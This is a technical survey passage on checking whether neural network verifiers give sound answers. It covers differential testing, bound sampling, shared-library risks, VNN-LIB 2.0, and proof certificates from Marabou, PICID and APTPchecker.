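Queries with known answers mostly use small, specially built networks, and some bugs may appear only on ordinary networks. Differential testing works on any query. The tester runs several verifiers on the query and treats disagreement about whether a counterexample exists as evidence of a bug. With only one verifier, the tester can run the network on sample inputs and check whether the neurons' values fall within the bounds the verifier computed.

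### Deciding which verifier is wrong

Take the small network again, with a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x) and x between −1 and 1, and add a false property:

- Property C: a₁ ≤ 0.5

Suppose one verifier returns unsat and another returns sat with the counterexample x = 0.8. Running the network on this input gives a₁ = 0.8, which violates the property, so the first verifier is wrong. If the second verifier returns x = 0.3 instead, the network gives a₁ = 0.3, which does not violate the property, so the second verifier has a bug.

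A counterexample settles the query only if it is real. With x = 0.3, both verifiers in the example are wrong, because Property C is still false. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) nevertheless treats the unsat answer as correct in such cases. A timeout doesn't contradict an unsat answer, so differential testing exposes a false unsat only if another tool finds a real counterexample.

Researchers have compared verifiers in this way since the field's early years. According to *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), the developers of the Sherlock verifier reported several false results from Reluplex and attributed them to floating-point arithmetic. The annual competition now makes the same comparison on a much larger scale. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, so developers can run the comparison on their own servers.

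### Generating queries with DeepGalaxy

Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, automated the search for disagreements. Their program takes a query, changes the network or the property at random, and runs several verifiers on the result. It can change a network in five ways:

- add random noise to the weights
- shuffle the weights coming into one neuron
- set a neuron's outgoing weights to 0
- reverse the sign of a neuron's input
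- swap two neurons in a layer

DeepGalaxy can change a property by adding to a constant, subtracting from it, removing it, or swapping two constants. For example, it might raise ε from 0.1 to 0.15. If the verifiers agree on the new query, DeepGalaxy keeps that query as a starting point for further changes.

A single change to the network can reverse the correct answer. Property A, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5, holds for the small network. Reversing the sign of the first neuron's input turns a₁ into ReLU(−x), so the sum becomes 2·ReLU(−x), which reaches 2 at x = −1. The correct answer changes from unsat to sat, and a verifier that still returns unsat has a bug.

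Xie and Zhang used DeepGalaxy to test Marabou, Neurify and ERAN (a verifier based on abstract interpretation), starting from a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each round took 39.6 seconds on average. They found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one, while the other three bugs remained unconfirmed. DeepGalaxy also counts crashes as bugs, and Xie and Zhang do not say how many of the five were wrong answers.

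If one verifier disagrees with all the others, DeepGalaxy treats that verifier as wrong, even though it may be the only one that is right. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives reason to distrust such votes. It tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems with known answers. On the problems where "safe" was correct, the tools answered "safe" 255 times and "unsafe" 215 times. Two tools, CBMC and Pinaka, gave 203 of the 215 wrong answers. If both were wrong about the same problem, they would outvote a third tool that was right. Running the counterexample through the network is more reliable, because a real counterexample proves that "safe" is wrong no matter how many verifiers gave that answer.

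Relusplitter, a newer benchmark generator, could allow a version of this test that uses only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues explain that Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but the property is harder to prove. For example, a neuron whose input z is always between 1 and 3 outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same value but has two ReLUs with uncertain phases. If a verifier returns sat for one version of the network and unsat for the other, one answer must be wrong, except in borderline cases where the two versions round differently.

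### Shrinking a failing query with DelBugV

A disagreement about a network with thousands of neurons shows that a bug exists but gives developers little idea where to look. DelBugV shrinks the network while keeping the disagreement, a technique programmers call delta debugging. It needs the query, the faulty verifier and a second verifier as a reference, and it repeats three steps:

1. Make the network smaller, while trying to keep its output similar at the counterexample that one of the verifiers returned.
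2. Run both verifiers on the smaller query.
3. Keep the change if the verifiers still contradict each other or the faulty one returns an invalid counterexample. Otherwise undo it and try a different change.

The process ends when no change works or time runs out. If the original fault is an invalid counterexample, DelBugV can work without the reference verifier.

The most effective change fixes the phases of a whole layer of ReLUs to match the counterexample. For Property C and x = 0.8, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, so DelBugV replaces them with x and 0. The property becomes x ≤ 0.5, which x = 0.8 still violates. If the faulty verifier still answers unsat, it has a bug that doesn't involve ReLUs, because none are left. If it now correctly answers sat, DelBugV restores the ReLUs, and the developer knows that the wrong answer depends on them.

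DelBugV also merges pairs of neurons. If both have the same phase at the counterexample, it averages their incoming weights and biases and adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate. If only one is active, it deletes the inactive one. The order in which DelBugV tried the pairs hardly affected the final network size, but it did affect how much work was wasted on failed merges. When DelBugV started with pairs of inactive neurons, 75.9% of attempted merges succeeded, compared with 37.2% in an arbitrary order.

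Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. It removed 96.8% of the neurons on average, and at least 95% in every case. The 11 ACAS Xu networks shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13, and a convolutional network shrank from 9,326 to 12.

In six of the 13 cases, the reduced network had only an input and an output layer, so the verifier was giving a wrong answer about a linear function. Faulty ReLU relaxations or branching rules can't explain these errors. A misread property or a numerical error in a solver is more likely, although Elsaleh and Katz report only the sizes of the reduced networks, not the causes of the bugs.

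The bug in the small query may also differ from the original one. After a change to the network, the faulty verifier could answer correctly and the reference verifier wrongly, and DelBugV would still detect a disagreement. Elsaleh and Katz think this is unlikely because each change affects only part of the network. They suggest using several reference verifiers and requiring them to agree.

### Comparing the bounds with real values

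Differential testing compares only final answers, and a wrong bound often leaves the final answer unchanged. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, also tests the bounds, using a check that Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the check compares neuron values from sampled runs of the network with the bounds the verifier computed. If a neuron's value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong.

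Suppose a bug sets the upper bound on a₁ to 0.4 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic then gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, which proves Property A. Since A is true, a correct verifier will agree, so differential testing misses the bug. But the same bound "proves" Property C, which is false. Running the network at x = 0.7 gives a₁ = 0.7, which exceeds the bound and reveals the bug whichever property is being checked. A random x has a 30% chance of exceeding 0.4, so ten random samples would expose the bug about 97% of the time.

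The check doesn't need a counterexample, so it can work on queries where every attack fails. It could probably have caught the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA without planted counterexamples, if the wrong bounds excluded values common in practice.

Smaller errors are much harder to find. If the wrong bound were 0.999, each sample would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it, and even 1,000 samples would miss it about 61% of the time. Errors in networks with many inputs are harder still to find. For example, a neuron that adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a true upper bound of 100. Random sums have a standard deviation of about 5.8, so a false bound of 50 is more than eight standard deviations above the average. Random samples would practically never exceed it, but setting every input to 1 would. A tester should therefore also search for inputs that push each neuron towards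 its limits, for instance by gradient ascent.

Branching also complicates testing because each case has its own bounds. In the case x ≤ 0, the correct upper bound on a₁ is 0, and x = 0.7 doesn't contradict it because that input belongs to another case. The tester therefore has to discard samples that break a case's assumptions. If each split halves the number of usable samples, only about one in a million remains after 20 splits. If the verifier drops a case by mistake, that case has no bounds to compare, so finding it would require a separate check that every sample belongs to a case the verifier has proved.

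ACT made ten errors at the 2026 competition, three of them on ACAS Xu, but these are weak evidence against the check on bounds. The right answer was sat for 47 of the ACAS Xu queries, and ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 of them, so at most one of its three errors was a false proof. The others must have been invalid or missing counterexamples, which the check doesn't address.

*ConstraintFlow* (2024) checks symbolically, rather than by sampling, whether the rule for each type of operation always gives valid bounds. The paper tests this method by putting random bugs into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a plus with a minus, a maximum with a minimum, or a lower bound with an upper one. The method detected the unsoundness for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for simple ones. But it checks rules written in its own specification language, so a programmer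 could still make the same mistake when writing the code for a graphics processor. Sampling is less thorough, but it tests the code that runs.

### When verifiers make the same mistake

Agreement between verifiers is strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent. If two verifiers each wrongly answer unsat on 2% of queries with hidden counterexamples, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of these queries.

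Now suppose that half of each verifier's errors come from a library they share. The library causes a false unsat on a share c = 1% of the queries, and each verifier's own bugs cause one on about r = 1.01% of the rest, so the total for each is still 2%. The chance that k verifiers are all wrong is c + (1 − c)rᵏ:

| Number of verifiers answering unsat | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, half of errors shared |
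|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.00% |

A second verifier makes an undetected false proof 50 times less likely if the verifiers' errors are independent, but with the shared library it only halves the risk, and a third verifier barely reduces it further.

The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was a real case of this. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same nine false proofs on one network when they split on neurons, so a user who compared only these two would have seen complete agreement.

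Shared components are common among the 2026 entrants, judging by the teams' own descriptions and, for NeuralSAT's use of auto_LiRPA, by Zhou and colleagues:

| Component | Purpose | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | Bound propagation | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple |
| Gurobi | Linear and mixed-integer programs | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright; optional for ACT and nnenum |
| GLPK | Linear programs | nnenum |
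| HiGHS | Linear programs | n2v |

Three of the top four verifiers therefore use Gurobi, but many of their answers don't depend on it because bound propagation settles those queries before a solver is needed. Two verifiers may also write the constraints they give Gurobi differently, so a numerical failure on one version may not occur on the other.

Verifiers can also share an error without sharing code. Bright's developers at the University of Kent wrote their own implementation of the published α and β methods, so a coding mistake in auto_LiRPA shouldn't affect Bright, but a mistake in the published formulas would.

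PyRAT, in third place, lists neither auto_LiRPA nor Gurobi, so it is the most promising source of a second opinion among the top four. But it is closed source, so outsiders can't easily check what it has in common with the others. It also had 396 fewer accepted unsat answers than α,β-CROWN, so there were at least that many α,β-CROWN proofs that PyRAT did not confirm. On Kaulen's benchmark of networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN proved 27 queries, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. An independent second opinion is therefore hardest to get on difficult queries, where users need it most.

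### A common grammar for properties

Two verifiers with correct algorithms can also disagree because they parse the property differently. On the small network, the property a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 is true, and a counterexample would need a₁ + a₂ > 1. If one verifier's parser, the code that reads the VNN-LIB file, treats ">" as "≥", the verifier will accept x = 1, where the sum is exactly 1, and return sat. This problem is realistic, since Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities at the 2026 competition.

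The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and developers wrote their own parsers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that this led to mutually incompatible variants of the language. The new version has a formal grammar, rules for types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query must declare the type and shape of every network input and output it uses. A parser that follows the standard must reject a reference to an element outside the declared shape, or a comparison between a 16-bit and a 32-bit number, instead of choosing its own interpretation.

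The type also specifies the intended arithmetic. A query with the type "float32" is about a network that computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the result may then be false for the program that runs. The old format didn't specify the arithmetic, so two verifiers could make different assumptions about it and give opposite answers to the same query.

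Even when a property is stated precisely, the meaning of the network is unsettled, because ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing the definitions that any network format must supply and defining VNN-LIB in terms of them. They also wrote the VNN-LIB standard in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check that it is consistent. But two verifiers could both follow the standard and still disagree about what an ONNX layer does.

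Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format. Verifiers used the old version when they couldn't parse something in the new one, so differences between parsers probably still affected some answers. The organisers plan to move fully to the new format in 2027.

The standard comes with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. These should reduce accidental disagreements, but if several verifiers used the same faulty parser, they would all check the same wrong property and agree. A program that validates counterexamples with that parser would make the same mistake, so giving it a separate parser would be safer.

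## Proofs built from linear arithmetic

Comparing verifiers works poorly on hard queries, where often only one tool finishes. Another approach is to require every unsat answer to come with a proof that a much simpler program can check. The verifier then doesn't have to be trusted, however large and complicated it is, because a false unsat answer should fail the check whatever caused it. SMT solvers commonly produce such proofs, as do SAT solvers, which look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. In 2022 Isac and colleagues knew of no neural network verifier that did the same, so they added proof production to Marabou.

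### Multipliers that expose a contradiction

Their proofs are based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Suppose a list of constraints has the form Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables, each row of A contains the coefficients of one constraint, and b contains the limits. The lemma states that no v satisfies every constraint exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ, one for each constraint, such that

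λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0.

If you multiply each constraint by its multiplier and add the results, the variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ a negative number. The list λ is called a Farkas certificate. It proves that the constraints contradict each other, because any v that satisfied all of them would also satisfy their sum. The lemma also guarantees that every contradictory list of linear constraints has a certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires the multipliers to be rational numbers, which a checker can handle without rounding.

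Property A shows how this works. In the small network, x lies between −1 and 1, a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), and the property is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5. The triangle relaxation gives the first two constraints below, and a counterexample would also have to satisfy the third:

- a₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2
- a₂ + x/2 ≤ 1/2
- −(a₁ + a₂) ≤ −1.5

With a multiplier of 1 for each of the constraints, they add up to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so there is no counterexample.

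To check this, a program only has to multiply and add. It doesn't need to know how the verifier found the multipliers, and it would reject wrong ones. For example, the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 give −a₁ − a₂ ≤ −2, which still contains variables.

A counterexample needs a₁ + a₂ > 1.5, but the third constraint also allows equality. This is safe because it only slightly enlarges the set to be ruled out. However, allowing equality prevents a proof of the property a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, which is also true, because x = 1 makes a₁ + a₂ exactly 1 and the constraints no longer contradict each other. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) handles a similar case by looking only for counterexamples that violate the property by at least 1/12, so its certificate doesn't rule out smaller violations. A checker that tracks strict inequalities could avoid this gap, because the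 constraints would add up to the contradiction 0 < 0.

A certificate proves its result only if the constraints it combines are true, and a wrong limit l or u would introduce a false triangle constraint. A complete proof therefore has to justify every bound it uses, and most of the work by Isac and colleagues is about doing this efficiently.

### How Marabou finds the multipliers

Marabou represents a query as a list of equations, with a lower and an upper bound for every variable. For Property A, let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs of the two ReLUs and s the sum of their outputs. The equations are

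1. z₁ − x = 0
2. −x − z₂ = 0
3. a₁ + a₂ − s = 0

The variables x, z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1. In a counterexample, s must be between 1.5 and 2. Marabou stores the two ReLU constraints separately.

Farkas' lemma takes a slightly different form here. The multipliers can have either sign, because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. Multiplying the equations and adding them produces one new equation with 0 on the right. The checker then computes the largest value the left-hand side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below 0, the equation can't hold.

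This form is also less sensitive to rounding. In the first form, a slightly wrong multiplier can keep a variable from cancelling completely. In the second, the same error still leaves a valid equation, and the certificate works as long as the largest value stays below 0.

Marabou gets the multipliers from Simplex, which works with a table of equations and a set of trial values that satisfy the equations but may violate some of the bounds. Simplex adds multiples of some rows to others and adjusts the values until they also satisfy the bounds, or until a row shows that some variable can't satisfy its bounds. Every row is a combination of the original equations, so the multipliers that produced that row give the certificate.

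Marabou can track how much of each original equation goes into a row by adding a label variable to each equation, such as t₁ for the first and t₂ for the second. If Simplex later subtracts equation 1 from equation 2, the result is −z₁ − z₂ − t₁ + t₂ = 0. The label coefficients, −1 and 1, are the multiples of equations 1 and 2 in this row. Marabou therefore doesn't have to search for a certificate after finding a contradiction.

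Marabou also uses the rows to tighten bounds during a run, sometimes thousands of times. Storing a separate proof for every new bound would take a lot of memory, and many of these bounds are not used in the final contradiction, so Isac and colleagues keep only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list can be used to derive the bound directly from the ones Marabou started with.

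Suppose Marabou is checking the case z₁ ≥ 0. Equation 1 gives x ≥ 0, with the list of multipliers (1, 0, 0). Equation 2 then gives z₂ ≤ 0. To justify this, Marabou multiplies the list for x by −1, the coefficient of x in z₂ = −x, and adds (0, 1, 0) for equation 2. The new list, (−1, 1, 0), gives −z₁ − z₂ = 0, so z₂ ≤ 0 follows from z₁ ≥ 0 without using the bound on x. Marabou stores only two lists per variable, however many times it tightens the bounds. If a variable's upper bound falls below its lower bound, subtracting the list for the lower bound from the list for the upper bound gives a certificate.

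### Bounds that depend on the ReLU

Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself, so no combination of equations can prove them. For example, a ReLU's input is never larger than its output. If Marabou has an upper bound of 7 on the input and derives an upper bound of 5 on the output, it can lower the input's bound to 5.

Marabou records such a step as a lemma, which contains the multipliers that prove the first bound and the name of the rule that leads to the second. The new bound can then serve as a starting point for later multipliers. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, which had five entries in 2022:

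- A positive lower bound on the output is also a lower bound on the input.
- A positive lower bound on the input is also a lower bound on the output.
- An upper bound on the output is also an upper bound on the input.
- If the input is at most 0, the output is at most 0.
- A positive upper bound on the input is also an upper bound on the output.

The triangle relaxation isn't on the list, so this method can't use the three-line proof of Property A. It has to split the query into cases instead.

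### A tree of cases

Suppose Marabou splits on the phase of the first ReLU:

- If the ReLU is inactive, then z₁ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0. The largest possible value of a₁ + a₂ − s is 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so equation 3 can't hold. The certificate is (0, 0, 1).
- If the ReLU is active, then z₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ = z₁. The multipliers (−1, 1, 0) prove z₂ ≤ 0, and the fourth rule gives a₂ ≤ 0. The largest possible value of a₁ + a₂ − s is now 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so equation 3 fails again.

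The complete proof is a tree with one split, one lemma and two leaves, each with a certificate. Proofs for larger networks have the same structure with many more splits. A branch can reuse multipliers from higher up the tree because splitting only tightens the bounds. The old multipliers may then prove a stronger bound than Marabou needs, but the proof is still valid.

The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, then goes through the tree one branch at a time. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query and updates the bounds accordingly. It also checks each lemma's multipliers and rule, and the certificate at each leaf. If the verifier skipped a case, a branch will be missing and the checker will reject the proof.

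Checking a proof is far simpler than verifying the network, and Isac and colleagues propose treating the checker as trusted code. The checker never divides, which makes it more numerically stable, but its additions and multiplications can still introduce rounding errors. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described a "formally verified and precise" checker as still under development, which suggests that the built-in one was neither. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have since written a checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proved it correct.

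### When rounding spoils a certificate

Marabou runs Simplex in floating-point arithmetic, so the multipliers can be slightly wrong. A small error makes no difference if the largest value should be −0.5, but it may make the certificate fail if that value should be just below 0. A failed certificate doesn't mean the answer is wrong, because the case may still be contradictory.

Isac and colleagues therefore pass each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, because such solvers typically avoid rounding errors. If cvc5 finds that the leaf's constraints contradict each other, the unsat answer stands, and a proof from the solver could replace the bad certificate. If it finds values that satisfy them all, including the ReLU constraints, Marabou has missed a counterexample.

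### The test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, covering four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of them, producing proofs with more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, about one in 19,000. A proof is valid only if every leaf is valid, so 97 of the 113 proofs (86%) passed. Most of the other 16 had very few rejected leaves, but one had many, possibly because its equations contained very small coefficients.

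cvc5 confirmed each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds. Isac and colleagues concluded that all of Marabou's answers were correct, even where its proofs were not. The test therefore showed that the method could produce proofs, but it had no false unsat to catch.

cvc5 is useful here only because Marabou has already broken the problem into small pieces. When Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, gave it whole ACAS Xu queries, it didn't solve any of them within two hours.

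Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was on average 66.5% quicker than solving the query. The true slowdown was probably larger, because the researchers had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% is unlikely to include the time Marabou lost without them.

Memory was a bigger problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) later measured 2022-style proofs for 82 unsat ACAS Xu queries. The proofs averaged about 302,000 lists of multipliers each, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each list has one entry per equation, and an ACAS Xu query has roughly 600 equations, so the average proof would take up about 1.5 gigabytes if every entry were stored as a 64-bit number. Of the 180 queries, 57 ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes.

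*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this approach and attributes much of the size of Marabou's proofs to splits, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Checking can also take longer than solving. On an image classifier with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, Isac and colleagues found that the average query took 1,278 seconds to solve and its proof 1,633 seconds to check. Their main contribution is a way to shrink the proofs by removing unnecessary lemmas.

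### What the proofs cover

The 2022 version supported ReLU networks and some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods. Isac and colleagues expected other piecewise-linear functions to work the same way, since each piece is linear and can become a branch of the tree. They left smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh for later.

By 2024 Marabou could handle more than ten types of nonlinear constraint and run on several processors at once, but Wu and colleagues reported that it could produce proofs with only some of its features, and not when solving in parallel. The 2025 experiments included a network with two further piecewise-linear functions. One was leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with 0, and the other was max pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs.

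In 2022, Marabou handled the active case of a split by adding the equation a = z to the table. Newer versions include a variable for the difference a − z from the start, so a split only has to change bounds. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new equations more than halved the running time of Simplex. Because splits no longer add equations, every list of multipliers in a proof also has the same length.

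PICID, the newest verifier in this line, combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which chooses the cases, with Marabou, which checks them for contradictions. PICID can also solve parts of a query in parallel and combine their proofs into one. So far it supports only ReLU networks.

Its proofs use Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an independent checker can read them. Alethe uses the first form of Farkas' lemma, which needs a multiplier for every bound, but Marabou records multipliers only for the equations. Isac and colleagues prove that the missing multipliers are easy to recover. In the inactive case above, for example, the left-hand side is a₁ + a₂ − s. The upper bounds on a₁ and a₂ and the lower bound on s each get a multiplier of 1, the absolute value of that variable's coefficient, and the variables cancel. PICID does this conversion in exact arithmetic. The independent checker,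 Carcara, also uses exact arithmetic, but nobody has formally proved it correct. Writing proofs in this format increased Marabou's average solving time on unsat queries by 18% to 60%, depending on the benchmark.

PICID recovers this time by using the proofs to guide its search. Suppose it assumes that neurons 3 and 8 are active and neuron 12 is inactive, and finds a contradiction. If the certificate doesn't use any bound that depends on neuron 12, then neurons 3 and 8 can't both be active, whether or not neuron 12 is. PICID can skip that combination in the rest of the search. α,β-CROWN learns similar facts from its own search, but PICID supplies a proof for each one, so a false one should be detected. On unsat queries, PICID without parallel solving was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs.

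### A false answer that the proof exposed

Before writing a certificate, PICID checks that the multipliers lead to a contradiction. If they don't, it marks the step as a hole, meaning that it has no proof for that case. Carcara can then check the rest of the proof and report where the holes are. The results with 16 processor cores were as follows:

| Benchmark | Unsat answers | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof produced |
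|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP (language) | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

On one Cersyve query, PICID wrongly answered unsat, while Marabou answered sat. PICID's proof had holes, which marked the cases where it could have missed the counterexample. This is better evidence for the method than the 2022 test because the verifier's mistake was real. It also means that a user should treat an unsat answer as "unknown" if its proof has holes, until another solver has dealt with them.

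Of PICID's 598 unsat answers, 527, or 88%, had a valid proof. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid, but that figure covers only the 532 proofs that Carcara finished checking. The largest group of answers without a valid proof is the 54 queries that PICID settled during preprocessing, when it simplifies the query and tightens the bounds before the main search. Neither Marabou nor PICID can yet produce proofs for this stage.

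### What a valid proof still leaves open

Preprocessing is a weakness even in the other proofs, because the checker starts from the simplified query. If preprocessing has made a bound too tight or removed a ReLU by mistake, the checker will confirm a proof about the wrong query. The same happens if the parser misreads the property or if the program that translates the network uses the wrong stride for average pooling, so all of this code still has to be correct.

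The proof also assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden switch that fooled MIPVerify exists in exact arithmetic too, so an exact checker would have rejected any proof of robustness. But the network that Jia and Rinard designed to fool CROWN violates its property only because of rounding at run time, so a verifier could produce a valid proof that the property holds.

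These proofs are also limited to piecewise-linear functions, so they don't cover the softmax and products of variables involved in Marabou's false answers on vision transformers in 2023. A rule requiring a proof with every unsat answer would have denied Marabou credit for those queries, even if its answers had been right.

Finally, the method is slow. With 16 cores and a limit of 90 minutes per query, PICID settled 155 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. NeuralSAT settled all 180 in the same study. Its unsat answers took 76 seconds on average, compared with 618 seconds for PICID. The largest networks in the PICID tests had 1,024 neurons.

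Isac and colleagues explain that PICID leaves out the fast relaxation methods that leading verifiers rely on, because these are harder to prove correct. α,β-CROWN's bounds are also combinations of linear inequalities, so Farkas' lemma applies to them in principle. But α,β-CROWN has no Simplex table to read the multipliers from, and Marabou's checker has no rule for the lines α,β-CROWN draws above and below each ReLU. α,β-CROWN's developers would have to record and justify each of those lines, for thousands of cases at a time on a graphics processor.

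## Proofs for branch-and-bound verifiers, and how to keep them small

α,β-CROWN has no Simplex table to supply multipliers, and recording every line it draws around a ReLU would be costly. It is much easier to record how the verifier divided the query into cases and let a checker refute each case again.

### Recording only the splits

Property B shows how little the verifier needs to record. The property is a₁ − a₂ − x ≤ 0.25, where a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). A counterexample would have to satisfy −a₁ + a₂ + x ≤ −0.25. The verifier splits at x = 0, where the first ReLU changes phase, and each leaf of the tree supplies two more constraints:

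- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is active, so a₁ − x ≤ 0. The output of the second is never negative, so −a₂ ≤ 0.
- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is inactive, so a₁ ≤ 0. The output of the second is never below its input, so −a₂ − x ≤ 0.

In both leaves the three constraints add up to 0 ≤ −0.25, so there is no counterexample. A Farkas certificate for either leaf would list the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. A record of the splits contains only "first ReLU active" and "first ReLU inactive", so the checker has to find the contradictions itself.

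Duong and colleagues turned this idea into a format called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). An activation pattern is a list of ReLUs with the phase of each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou all use branch and bound, so each can produce a proof with one extra instruction that writes a case's activation pattern to the proof whenever the verifier shows that the case contains no counterexample.

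In the paper's example, a network with four ReLUs needs four leaves:

- ReLU 4 inactive
- ReLU 4 active, ReLU 2 inactive
- ReLUs 4, 2 and 1 active
- ReLUs 4 and 2 active, ReLU 1 inactive

The first of these leaves covers eight of the 16 possible combinations of phases. The proof is a readable text file, similar in style to VNN-LIB. It leaves out the weights and biases, because the checker can read them from the ONNX file.

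### How the checker refutes each leaf

APTPchecker first confirms that the tree is complete, with an active and an inactive branch at every split. If the verifier missed a case, the tree would have a gap, as with Marabou's proofs.

APTPchecker then writes the network, the input limits and the negated property as a mixed-integer program, with a phase variable for each ReLU. For each leaf, it fixes the phases in the pattern and calls Gurobi. It certifies the proof only if Gurobi reports that every leaf is infeasible, meaning that no values satisfy all the constraints.

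Many phases are usually still open at a leaf, so Gurobi may have to do more branching. A tree with no splits would be a valid proof of any true property, but the checker would then have to solve the whole query. An APTP proof is therefore mainly a plan for dividing the checker's work.

Because the checker doesn't use the verifier's bounds, the verifier can use any relaxation or cutting plane. If a wrong sign in one of them led to a false unsat, at least one leaf would contain a counterexample, and Gurobi should find it. But checking can take longer than solving, since Gurobi has to redo on CPUs what the verifier did on a GPU.

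Duong and colleagues use three optimisations to make checking faster:

- **Stabilisation:** the checker computes bounds on the input of every ReLU and fixes any phase that can't change, which removes a phase variable from every leaf.
- **Pruning:** after refuting a leaf, the checker tries the case that the verifier split to create it. If Gurobi can refute this larger case too, the checker skips the rest of that branch and moves up another level.
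- **Parallel checking:** different processor cores work on different leaves.

Stabilisation increased the number of solved queries by 36%, pruning by 5%, and the two together by 46%. The largest tree had more than 10,000 leaves to check without either technique, and at most 1,000 with both.

### Results for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

Duong and colleagues tested APTPchecker on 400 unsat queries for eight fully connected and eight convolutional networks, which had between 64 and 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. Each query had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for solving and proof checking combined. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker finished 363 queries (91%), and Marabou with its own checker finished 70 (18%).

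These figures mix the speed of the verifiers with that of the checkers. For a more direct comparison, Duong and colleagues extracted APTP proofs from 54 queries that Marabou had solved:

| Checker | Median time | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| APTPchecker | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

The checkers were about equally fast on easy proofs, but APTPchecker was about 20 times as fast on the hardest ones. The median and mean headings must be swapped in the conference slides, because 54 runtimes with a median of 204 seconds can't have a mean of 4 seconds.

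The researchers also ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two configurations each. The verifiers solved between 337 and 400 of the queries, and APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting proofs. In the best configurations, α,β-CROWN's proofs had 230 leaves on average and NeuralSAT's had 95. But NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, averaging 601 open phases compared with 414 for α,β-CROWN's. Checking time varied widely relative to solving time, because it depends on both the number of leaves and their difficulty. Duong and colleagues suggest that NeuralSAT could split more often, which would give the checker more but easier leaves.

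The test included only queries that verifiers had answered with unsat, and no known false answers, so it measures how many good proofs the checker accepts but not how many bad ones it rejects. It also left out residual networks, which the checker doesn't support yet, and ACAS Xu, which verifiers can solve by splitting the input box instead of splitting on neurons. The proof format isn't designed for input splitting.

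### Trusting Gurobi

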